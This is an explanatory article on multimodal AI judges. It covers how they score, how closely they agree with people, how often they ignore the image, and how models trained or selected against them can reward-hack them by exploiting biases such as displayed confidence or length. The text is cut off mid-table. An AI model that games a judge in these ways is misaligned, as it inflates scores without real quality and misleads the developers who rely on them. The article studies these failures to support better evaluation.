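# Reward hacking of multimodal AI judges, and what their scores can measure

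## What is a multimodal judge, and how can a model please it without improving?

A multimodal large language model (MLLM), which many papers call a vision-language model, is a language model that takes images as input along with text, and sometimes video or audio. An MLLM judge scores or compares the outputs of other models, such as answers to questions about a photograph, captions, or images generated from a text prompt. Researchers report these scores as benchmark results and also use them as the reward in training, where a model learns to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly. A model can raise its score by getting better at the task or by producing more of something the judge overrates, and it is impossible to tell which happened from the score alone.

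### What the judge receives and returns

A judge of written answers receives the image, the question, the response under review and a set of instructions. Some set-ups add a reference answer, or a rubric that lists the criteria or describes what each score means. The prompt in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) is typical. It tells the judge to analyse the image, use that analysis to evaluate the response, and end with "Score: X". It also includes a rubric that describes each score, starting from 1 for a poor response, and tells the judge to ignore the response's length, though nothing enforces that instruction.

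*MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark of judges' biases, also requires judges to write detailed feedback before giving a score, on the theory that explaining their reasons makes their scores less arbitrary. When a judge writes its reasoning before its score, and that score is used as the reward in training, researchers call the judge a generative reward model.

### The forms of judging

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models in three forms of judging. A judge might, for example, be shown a photograph of a street with three bicycles.

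- **Pointwise scoring.** The judge sees one response, "There are two bicycles", and returns a number from 1 to 5, say 2.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The judge sees "two bicycles" next to "three bicycles" and picks the better one, or declares a tie.
- **Batch ranking.** The judge sees four captions of the street and returns them in order of quality, for example C, A, D, B. Chen and colleagues allowed no ties here.

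*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (June 2026) still used the same three settings. The choice of setting matters because a pairwise verdict records which answer won but not by how much. When two answers are nearly equal, anything that tips the judge toward one gives it a full win.

Most work on generated images measures whether the picture matches its prompt. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) turns the prompt into a single yes-or-no question. For the prompt "The moon is over the cow", the model receives the image and is asked whether the figure shows exactly that. The score, called VQAScore, is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes". An image that scores 0.83 might score 0.85 with a slightly clearer moon. *DEPICT* (October 2026) still uses the VQAScore prompt for one part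 of its score and adds many smaller questions.

An older method scores an image by adding up the answers to small questions. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean". A language model (GPT-3 at the time) picks out the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, such as "Is the dog wet?" and "What animal is in the picture?". A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and a question is dropped if the two models disagree. A model that accepts images then answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones. If six questions remain and the only mismatch is that the dog is dry, the image scores 5/6, or 0.83, and the developer can see what went wrong. The method in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) also links the questions,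 so that "Is the dog wet?" depends on there being a dog.

The score depends heavily on how the small answers are combined. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the five elements that are present and 0.1 to the wetness. The ordinary average is 0.77, the geometric mean is 0.62, and the product is 0.06. All three rules are in use. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes one benchmark that averages and another measure that multiplies the "yes" probabilities, while GenEval2, a benchmark for image generators, uses both an ordinary and a geometric mean. Under an average, a model can fail one hard element in every picture and still score fairly well. Under all three rules, the questions come from the prompt, so a hand with six fingers doesn't lower the score if no question asks about hands.

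### Why judges took over

Older automatic metrics compare an answer with a reference by matching words or by measuring the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text or an image. Chen and colleagues object that these metrics miss both finer criteria and context. If the reference is "a man is riding a horse", word overlap gives full marks to "a horse is riding a man" and very few to "someone on horseback".

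Image metrics had a similar problem. The standard one, CLIPScore, measures how close a picture's embedding is to its prompt's embedding. Lin and colleagues point out that the underlying text encoder can treat a sentence as a bag of words, so it represents a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse in much the same way. They ran CLIPScore on Winoground, a test in which each item has two images and two captions to match up. It got 7.8% of the items entirely right, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people. Another approach was to have a model caption the picture and compare the caption with the prompt, but Hu and colleagues note that the caption may leave out what matters.

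People can do all of this, but Lin and colleagues call human evaluation expensive and difficult to reproduce. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, Lambert (2026) estimates that one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a frontier model costs less than a cent. How closely model judgements match human ones on ordinary outputs has to be measured, and it varies with the form of judging. Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has the reverse.

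That trade looks attractive for a benchmark, where steady scores make models easy to compare. For example, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) reports GenEval2 scores from the benchmark's official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and has a second model, InternVL3.5-38B, answer the same questions as a cross-check. The trade is riskier in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists LLM judges, keyword checkers and answer matchers among the automated rewards that more and more systems rely on. Rubrics have extended such rewards to tasks that have no single checkable answer. If the same judge supplies both the reward and the benchmark score, whatever the model learned to exploit in training will also raise its benchmark score.

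### Proxy reward and reward hacking

Nobody can write a formula for "a good answer", so training optimises a proxy reward, an automatic score that stands in for the quality people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the true quality of an output minus its proxy reward. They argue that when the grader is itself an AI model, the target is that model's approximation of human values, which is a step further from the values themselves, and the reward inherits the model's blind spots.

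Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for. Wang and colleagues define it more narrowly, requiring the true quality to fall. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* also counts cases where the score rises and the quality stays the same. The wider definition seems more practical, since a rising score also misleads developers when quality hasn't changed.

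The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Lambert gives Goodhart's own version, that an observed statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to steer the outcome, and the popular one, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang and colleagues describe how this happens in training. Early on, outputs with high scores are better. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the grader's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

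Reward hacking differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A model that has hacked its judge will score well on new examples too, so testing it on them does not reveal the hacking if the same judge marks the answers.

### Random error, fixed bias and exploited bias

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question about a picture, and their true quality is 8, 7, 6 and 5. The judge is accurate except that it adds 4 points to any answer that displays confidence, and only the last one does. The scores are therefore 8, 7, 6 and 9, and the worst answer wins. The judge's average error is only 1 point, but its error on the winning answer is 4 points.

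An average error of 1 point can also be harmless. A judge with a fixed bias that adds 1 point to every answer still ranks the answers in the same order. Some biases affect answers unevenly but depend on things the model cannot control. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that language-model judges tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the rubric's list. The model's response cannot change that order, so the model has no obvious way to exploit the preference, and shuffling the options reduces the effect.

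The judge might instead add its 4 points to one of the four answers at random. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call an error random when, among responses of the same true correctness, it does not depend on the question or the response. A model cannot learn to earn a bonus that does not depend on its answer. If a pass/fail grader accepts 20% of wrong answers (its false pass rate) and rejects 10% of right ones, wrong answers earn 0.2 on average and right ones 0.9. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so the training signal is weaker but still favors right answers.

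The display of confidence is different because the model controls it. Gupta and Joshi call a wrong acceptance exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that trigger. If one answer in a hundred carries the display, the judge's average error is 0.04 points, and an audit before training would probably pass the judge. Once training has put the display into every answer, the average error is 4 points, even though the judge's bias hasn't changed.

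In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on text-only arithmetic tasks with deliberately faulty graders. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the models' final performance. But a grader that passed any output containing the word "python" drove their true performance to nearly zero.

### Pressure from training

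Many of these systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers and the judge scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. It never compares an answer with an absolute standard. The table applies the formula to the four answers with an accurate judge, the judge that rewards confidence, and the judge that adds 4 points to one answer at random. For the last judge, the results are averaged over the four answers that could receive the bonus.

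| True quality | Advantage, accurate judge | Advantage, judge that rewards confidence | Average advantage, random bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.34 | +0.45 | +0.65 |
| 7 | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.15 |
| 6 | −0.45 | −1.34 | −0.29 |
| 5 (confident) | −1.34 | +1.34 | −0.52 |

The random bonus doesn't change how the answers rank, but it roughly halves the training signal for the best one. The confidence bonus makes the most strongly discouraged answer in the group the most strongly encouraged. Gupta and Joshi describe GRPO as amplifying whatever the grader accepts.

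Dividing by the standard deviation makes a trivial preference of the judge affect training as much as a strong one whenever nothing else separates the answers in a group. If three answers score 7.0 and a fourth scores 7.1, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, more than any answer in the table. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division because it gives extra weight to groups whose scores hardly vary.

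Most set-ups also charge the model for drifting away from where it started. The charge is a multiple, β, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model and is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

Lambert derives the ideal solution, in which the probability of each answer is its starting probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers are equally good but only the confident one gets the 4-point bonus, training multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(4/β), which is about 55 when β is 1 and about 2.7 when β is 4. A heavier penalty (a larger β) limits the damage, but it holds back deserved points at the same rate, because the formula has no term for how an answer earned its score.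 A habit that the starting model already shows fairly often also incurs little penalty as it spreads, and a display of confidence is probably such a habit.

### Pressure from selection

Best-of-N sampling involves no training, so the underlying model doesn't change. The model draws N outputs for the same prompt, a scoring model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. According to Lambert, this typically moves the outputs much less from the starting model, in KL terms, than reinforcement learning does.

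It can still go wrong in a single step. With the four answers above, best-of-4 under the judge that rewards confidence returns the answer of quality 5, while a random pick would average 6.5. A larger N makes a rare flaw more likely to appear. If one answer in twenty has the display, a batch of 4 has a 19% chance of containing at least one such answer, and a batch of 32 has an 81% chance.

Random error also affects selection much more than training, because training averages over many groups while best-of-N uses the top score from a single batch. Under the random 4-point bonus, whichever answer receives the bonus wins, so best-of-4 does no better than the blind pick. If the bonus is reassigned at random each time the answers are scored, scoring every answer several times and averaging would fix the problem. Averaging would not fix the judge that rewards confidence, because the confident answer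 gets the 4 points every time.

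## How well do these judges agree with people on ordinary outputs?

Researchers check a judge by having people rate some of the same outputs and comparing the verdicts. By late 2026, judges rank models in nearly the same order as people do, but they still disagree with people on many individual outputs. These disagreements matter more for training and best-of-N, which act on single verdicts, than for leaderboards, which depend mainly on the order.

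### Measures of agreement

For scores on a scale, agreement is usually measured by correlation, which is 1 when the judge's scores rise and fall exactly with people's and 0 when the two are unrelated. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation (ρ) uses only their ranks. If people give four captions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1, even though the judge scores every caption one point higher than people do.

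For comparisons, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the output that people picked. Random guessing scores 50% on average. A closely related measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If 78% of pairs are in the same order and the other 22% are in opposite orders, τ is 0.56.

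Raw agreement misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people accept 90 of 100 answers. A judge that accepts all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time without looking at a single one. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each gave its usual mix of verdicts at random. Here it is also 90%, so κ is 0. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 4 where people gave a 5. In *AxE* (2026), a November benchmark of video generators, the judge (Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro) agreed with people on 87% of 578 event pairs, with a κ of 0.72, which implies chance agreement of about 54%.

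### How a judge can rank models well and still err often

A judge can get many individual pairs wrong and still rank two models correctly if the gap between them is large enough. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and people prefer model A's answer on 600 of them. A judge agrees with people on 70% of the pairs and errs equally often whichever model people preferred. On average, it gives 180 of A's wins to B and 120 of B's wins to A, so A still wins, 540 to 460, despite the 300 errors. Chance would reverse the order in about 3 of every 1,000 such tests. But if people preferred A by 520 to 480, the judge would on average give A 508 wins, and the order would come out wrong nearly 30% of the time.

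This only works if the errors affect both models at the same rate. If B writes in a style that the judge overrates, all 300 errors might fall on pairs that A should have won, and B would win 700 to 300 in the judge's verdicts. Pairwise accuracy is 70% in both cases.

*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agent systems on 239 tasks that each called for a finished video, such as a lesson or a data story, made entirely with code. Three panels of AI judges scored the videos, and people compared them blind in pairs. The judges' ranking of the nine systems correlated with people's at ρ = 0.98. Both rankings had GPT-6 Astra first and Claude Opus 5.5 second, and they differed only in the order of the last two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On single pairs of videos, though, the judges agreed with people only 73% of the time.

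The same benchmark shows why correcting for chance matters more as models improve. The judges also answered pass-or-fail questions about each video, and the two leading systems passed about 97% of them. Two graders who each passed 97% at random would agree 94% of the time.

### The 2024 benchmark

The *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark set the pattern for many later studies. Chen and colleagues collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including ones for captioning, mathematics and charts. Six models wrote about 17,000 responses. Eleven models then judged responses in the three forms described earlier, and six of the paper's authors provided the human judgments.

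GPT-4V came closest to people on all three tasks. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.490 with theirs. In pairwise comparisons, it agreed with them 63.6% of the time when ties counted and 77.3% when they didn't. For batch rankings, Chen and colleagues measured the edits needed to turn the judge's list into people's, on a scale where 0 means the lists are identical, and GPT-4V averaged 0.361. Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.304 with people's, mainly because it gave nearly everything about 4 out of 5.

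Chen and colleagues concluded that the judges' pairwise choices matched people's more closely than their scores or batch rankings did. The three measures use different units, so they are hard to compare directly. If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.49 would mean that the judge and people put about 66% of pairs in the same order. That is still below the 77% for pairwise choices, but that figure leaves out ties, which removes the closest pairs and probably explains part of the gap. The distance measure for batch rankings is high even for small disagreements, since swapping two neighbours in a list of four gives 0.5.

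The averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4V's pairwise accuracy without ties ran from 64.7% on science questions to 92.2% on AI-generated images.

### Images and charts in 2026

*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image generation and editing models on tasks ranging from artworks to screenshots. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated it on the same four. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, then compared the judge's ratings with that same average. The last column shows how far the judge's ratings were above or below people's, with all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

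| Criterion | Correlation, one person with the others | Correlation, judge with people | Judge's average difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Content coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Visual defects | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

On three of the four criteria, the judge predicted people's ratings better than another person did. A judge can do this just by being more consistent than one person, and still be much less accurate than a panel's majority vote. Suppose three raters each pick the better of two images 80% of the time and err independently. Any two of them would agree on only 68% of pairs, while a judge that never erred would agree with each of them on 80% and with their majority on about 90%.

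The exception is visual defects, such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts, which the judge scored too leniently by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The average error is small, but it is mostly toward leniency and depends on defects that the image generator controls.

The judge agreed less with people about images from the strongest generator, GPT-Image-1. On images made from a text prompt alone, the correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the other nine models. People gave GPT-Image-1's images an average of 0.91 out of 1, with little variation, and agreed less with one another about them. A judge that can tell bad images from good ones will do well on a mixed batch, but it may be of little use when all the images are good.

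Agreement was closer on charts. In *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents built charts and dashboards from spreadsheets and other data, and experts spent about six hours writing each rubric. The researchers compared five judges with people on 210 tasks containing more than 3,000 rubric items. The best judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a weighted κ of 0.821, against 0.903 between people. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 0.778. The detailed rubrics probably explain much of this agreement, because judging whether a chart has the right axis leaves less room for taste than judging its aesthetic quality.

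Meng and colleagues also ranked five agents. Four of the judges produced the same order as people, and GPT-4o swapped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which gives a τ of 0.8. The main judge had scored those two agents only 0.3 points apart. The five agents' scores ranged from 13 to 44, so most of the order was easy to get right.

### Which pairs judges get wrong

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-JudgeBench, which is designed to separate the kinds of mistakes that a single accuracy figure combines. The benchmark has 3,712 pairs of responses to questions about images, in ten subtasks. Some pairs contain correct and incorrect reasoning of similar length. Others differ greatly in length. In the rest, both responses reach the right answer, but the researchers planted a mistake in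 the reasoning of one. Every subtask uses correctness as the standard, so the benchmark measures something narrower than people's preferences.

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 65% of all pairs, GPT-5 with thinking on in 57%, and GPT-4.1 in 50%. Accuracy varied far more between subtasks than between these judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 99% of the planted mistakes that were misreadings of the image. For short reasoning, it picked the correct response in 87% of pairs when two different models wrote the responses, but in only 74% when the same model wrote both. Differences in style between two models seem to make the choice easier.

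The judges did worst on pairs that matched a correct answer given without reasoning, such as "Final Answer: X", with a long and wrong chain of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer 23% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 4% of the time. These pairs are unusually hard because the researchers built them from questions that every model they sampled had got wrong. The general-purpose judges also had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. But a judge that didn't know the answer and had to guess would be right about half the time, so a score of 4% means that GPT-4.1 almost always chose the long response.

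Such pairs make up about a quarter of the benchmark. The subtask results imply that without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 79% and GPT-4.1 66%. So the overall score depends heavily on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark's designers included.

### Where judges stood in late 2026

Benchmarks for reward models test whether a judge picks the better of two outputs. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were the best judges on *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), but scored only 72%. Newer judges were tested on the text-to-image pairs of the harder *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 70.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4%.

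*Multimodal RewardBench 2* has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing text and images together, and reasoning with images. It uses pairs on which human experts strongly agreed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 66% and 75%, compared with more than 90% for people. GPT-4o, which had tied for the lead on the first benchmark, scored 59%.

In October 2026, *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* still called this benchmark the current standard and put frontier judges 10 to 25 points below human agreement. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are older than the leading models of December 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

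The same paper shows how much a judge's measured accuracy can depend on the test procedure. On VL-RewardBench, another test of judges, GPT-4o's published accuracy is 65.4%. When the researchers had it score each response separately and counted the higher score as its choice, its accuracy was 79.9%. With the same method, Llama 3.2 11B Vision rose from about 38% to 76.6%. The researchers decided not to report their figures as benchmark results, because readers would have compared them with the leaderboard.

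Results on video vary even more. *VideoGen-Agent* (September 2026), a paper on training agents to make videos, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of three raters on 92.0% of 600 pairs. Agreement was lowest on videos that required procedural knowledge. *AVENUE* (September 2026) tested judges on edited videos with sound and found that Qwen3-Omni agreed with people on 67.0% of pairs, while people agreed with one another on only 71.1%. Part of the difference between the two papers is probably because the majority of three raters is more consistent than a single rater.

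*AVENUE* treats Qwen3-Omni's result as close to the human one. This is true for pairwise agreement, but the gap is wider for Kendall's τ, which is 0.353 for the judge and 0.546 between people.

Agreement can also be modest when a judge marks outputs of several types as correct or incorrect. In *Modality Maturity Index* (August 2026), a benchmark of models that produce several kinds of media, a Gemini judge and people each accepted between 50% and 60% of outputs. Scott's π, which is similar to κ, was 0.41, corresponding to raw agreement of about 70%. Many of the outputs came from other Gemini models, so a bias toward its own model family may have affected the judge's verdicts.

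For speech, how researchers present the clips can affect the verdict. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on single recordings tended to choose by position when researchers joined two clips into one. It also cites evidence that several audio models keep much of their score with the sound removed, and image judges have a similar problem.

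### Agreement between judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so many papers compare their judge with a second judge instead, and the results tend to look excellent. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a visual reasoning benchmark from October 2026, judges from three vendors graded five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Any two judges agreed on at least 96% of items, with κ above 0.91, and all three ranked the models in the same order.

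*MSBench* (2026), a November benchmark of video generators, reports a correlation of 0.996 between the rankings of 14 systems under two judges. The rankings are based on a final score, and the judges supply only four of its parts. For those four parts, the correlations ran from 0.75 to 0.98. Scores for single videos depended more on the choice of judge, particularly for physical plausibility.

Checking one judge against another can rule out a quirk of one judge, but not a mistake that both make. Suppose two judges each get 10 of 100 pairs wrong. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 82 pairs. If they get the same 10 wrong, they will agree on all 100. For judges of a given accuracy, higher agreement means more shared errors. Models trained on similar data may well share some errors.

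Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, measured how often a judge agreed with a vision-language model and with people on the same 250 cases. The model answered questions about images and wrote out its reasoning. The judge read the question and the reasoning, without the image, and predicted the answer. Five people did the same for 50 cases each. The judge agreed with the model on 94.3% of cases and with the people on 83.3%.

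The judge and the model were each correct only about 76% of the time. Together with the 94.3%, this implies that they gave the same wrong answer in roughly a fifth of the cases. This is partly due to the design, because faulty reasoning leads readers to a faulty answer, and it often misled the people too. Even so, a researcher who saw only the 94.3% could easily have overestimated how often the judge was right.

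*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges from OpenAI and Google on 250 answers to questions that Korean internet users had asked about images. The judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. The correlation with people was 0.82, which may overstate agreement because the annotators rated how appropriate GPT-5-mini's judgements were instead of scoring the answers themselves. Choi and colleagues found that most cases of low agreement came from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency.

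Judges may share a bias even when they often disagree. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 pairs of photo critiques, one by a model and one by a person, and asked which would help the photographer more. All four made the same choice in only 50.0% of pairs. When the researchers shortened the models' critiques from 50–150 words to 30–60, every judge chose them less often, by 6 to 19 percentage points. Longer critiques may be more useful, but if part of the effect is a bias towards length, comparing one of these judges with another wouldn't reveal it.

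### Outputs that nobody had optimised

These figures describe outputs that nobody had optimised against the judge, except perhaps in *VideoGen-Agent*, whose pairs may include videos from an agent trained on such a judge's scores. As with the judge that rewards confidence, average agreement depends on how common each kind of output is, and optimisation changes those proportions.

GPT-4.1's results on M-JudgeBench illustrate how much this could matter. It was right in 4% of the pairs that set a bare correct answer against a long wrong one, and in 66% of the others. If the first kind made up 2% of a validation sample, GPT-4.1 would score about 65%, so the weakness would barely affect its score. If a model then learned to write long wrong answers until such pairs made up half the total, the score would fall to about 35%. Best-of-N can also increase the share of these pairs.

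## Do the judges check the answer against the image?

A judge can agree with people most of the time without using the image much, because wrong answers are often vaguer or worse argued than right ones. Researchers test whether a judge uses the image by changing only one part of its input and seeing whether the score changes. These tests show that judges check a response closely against the question but much less closely against the image. Even judges released in 2026 miss many errors visible in the image.

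### Changing one thing at a time

In the earlier example, the photograph shows three bicycles and the response is "There are three bicycles". The score should fall if, for example, we replace the photograph with one of a beach or change the response to "two bicycles", but it should stay the same if we only brighten the photograph slightly.

A good judge has to keep its scores steady when a change is harmless and adjust them when a change is serious. A judge that gives every response 8 out of 10 passes only the first test, while one that scores at random may seem to pass the second because its scores vary after any change.

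The method doesn't need people to rate every response, because the researchers know in advance whether the score should rise or fall. Its weakness is that some of the changes, such as replacing the photograph with a black square, are artificial and rarely occur in real judging runs.

### Removing or swapping the image

*MM-JudgeBias* applies nine such changes, each designed to expose one bias. Its 1,804 samples use images from 29 existing benchmarks, including photographs, charts, tables and app screens. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new questions about the images, and 12 annotators approved a question only if it could not be answered without the image. Three models wrote the responses, and 26 models scored them from 1 to 10 before and after each change.

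For changes that should lower the score, the benchmark uses a measure called Bias-Deviation, the share of the available points that the judge takes away:

Bias-Deviation = average of max(original score − new score, 0) / (original score − 1)

If a response scores 9 with its image and 3 with a black square instead, the score drops by 6 of a possible 8 points, which gives 0.75. If the score stays at 9 or rises to 10, the result is 0.

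For changes that should make no difference, the measure is Bias-Conformity:

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |original score − new score| / largest possible change

If brightening the photograph lowers a score from 8 to 7, the result is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, because the score could have changed by at most 7 points (down to 1). For both measures, 1 is ideal. The table gives the average over all judges.

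| Change | Right reaction | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the image with a black one | Lower score | 0.287 |
| Delete the question | Lower score | 0.317 |
| Do both | Lower score | 0.547 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Lower score | 0.976 |
| Swap in an unrelated image | Lower score | 0.516 |
| Add a description of the image to the question | Same score | 0.856 |
| Add an irrelevant image to a text-only task | Same score | 0.905 |
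| Rotate, recolour or otherwise alter the image | Same score | 0.835 |
| Write keywords or the question onto the image | Same score | 0.874 |

The judges deducted nearly all the available points when a response belonged to a different question, but only about half when it belonged to a different image. One question required adding up figures from a financial report. When the researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants, the judge wrote in its feedback that the image was unrelated, but treated the mismatch as irrelevant to the task and scored the response on its internal consistency.

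The averages hide enormous differences between models.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | No image or question | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 0.913 | 0.738 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 | 0.675 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.647 |
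| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.570 |

The last column makes weak judges look better than they are, because a judge that gave every response the same score would still average 0.444, with 0 on the first five tests and 1 on the other four. GPT-5.1's 0.616 is closer to that average than to a perfect score. General ability doesn't explain the judges' ranking, since an 8B open model reacted more to missing images than o3 and GPT-5.1 did.

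Random variation between runs also affects both measures. The judges' scores had an average variance of 0.8 between runs, so two runs on the same input would typically differ by about a point. For a response that scores around 8, this alone would produce a Bias-Deviation of about 0.07 and a Bias-Conformity of about 0.86. GPT-4.1 mini's reaction to black images is therefore no stronger than chance would produce, and much of the instability under changes meant to be harmless may be noise. Some of those changes may not be harmless, since mirroring an image can change the right answer to a question about left and right. Still, *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports that an irrelevant image can affect the verdicts of judges evaluating text, even though their guidelines told them to disregard the image.

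A judge that receives a black square should arguably decline to give a score, but the original prompt didn't allow that. The researchers therefore let three judges answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so in 17% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B in 6.5%. In the cases they still scored, all three reacted even less to missing inputs than before. For Qwen3-VL, the average over the three removal tests fell from 0.377 to 0.176, presumably because it now declined the cases it used to mark down.

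Instructions help somewhat. When the prompt told the judge to inspect the question, the image and the response one by one, Qwen3-VL's overall average rose from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645, but LLaVA-Critic's barely changed. Reasoning before answering also improved most of the models tested both with and without it.

### When a low score is a false alarm

A subtler test edits the image so that a wrong response becomes right. If the response says "two bicycles" and the photograph shows three, the researcher erases one. A judge that checks the image should now change its verdict.

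*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* applied this test to nine judges. Its grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus the share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image. The subtraction corrects for judges whose verdicts are unstable. A low score may mean that the judge ignores images, or that it reads the original photograph well but fails to detect the edit.

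To tell these apart, the researchers added a second test that leaves the image unchanged. The judge scores a correct response and a copy with one planted visual error. The two texts are equally plausible, so a judge that ignored the image would score the correct one higher at most half the time. Llama 3.2 11B Vision scored the correct one higher every time, though on only 22 science questions, while its grounding score was 0. Anyone who ran only the first test would have concluded that the model never used the image.

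Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, did best on both tests, with an average grounding score of 0.70 and a detection rate of 87%. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.20 and 50%, and a 50% detection rate is no better than a judge could achieve without the image.

This explanation doesn't excuse the low scores in *MM-JudgeBias*, because a black square or a herd of elephants is hard to miss. But it suggests that the fairest way to test a judge is to keep the image unchanged and add an error to the response.

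### Planting one error

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors on a large scale. Their benchmark, FOCUS, covers both written answers about images and images generated from prompts. They took 600 questions and 750 image prompts from existing benchmarks, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write good answers and Gemini 3 Pro Image to generate good images.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was then instructed to introduce one type of error into each written answer. In a list of fruit on a table, for example, it changed the strawberries to raspberries. For pictures, it wrote an editing instruction, such as making a shadow point towards the light, and the image model carried it out. Annotators compared every edited version with its original. They threw out edits that were nonsensical or too obvious and sorted the rest into about 3,100 harmful edits and 1,000 harmless ones.

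Four judges from 2026 then evaluated the results at their highest reasoning settings. Khan and colleagues counted an error as missed if the score didn't change in pointwise judging, or if the judge failed to choose the original in pairwise judging. The table shows the percentage of harmful edits missed with the simplest prompt.

| Judge | Written answers, pointwise | Written answers, pairwise | Images, pointwise | Images, pairwise |
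|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 | 13.1 | 46.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 15.7 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 22.8 | 53.1 | 36.1 |
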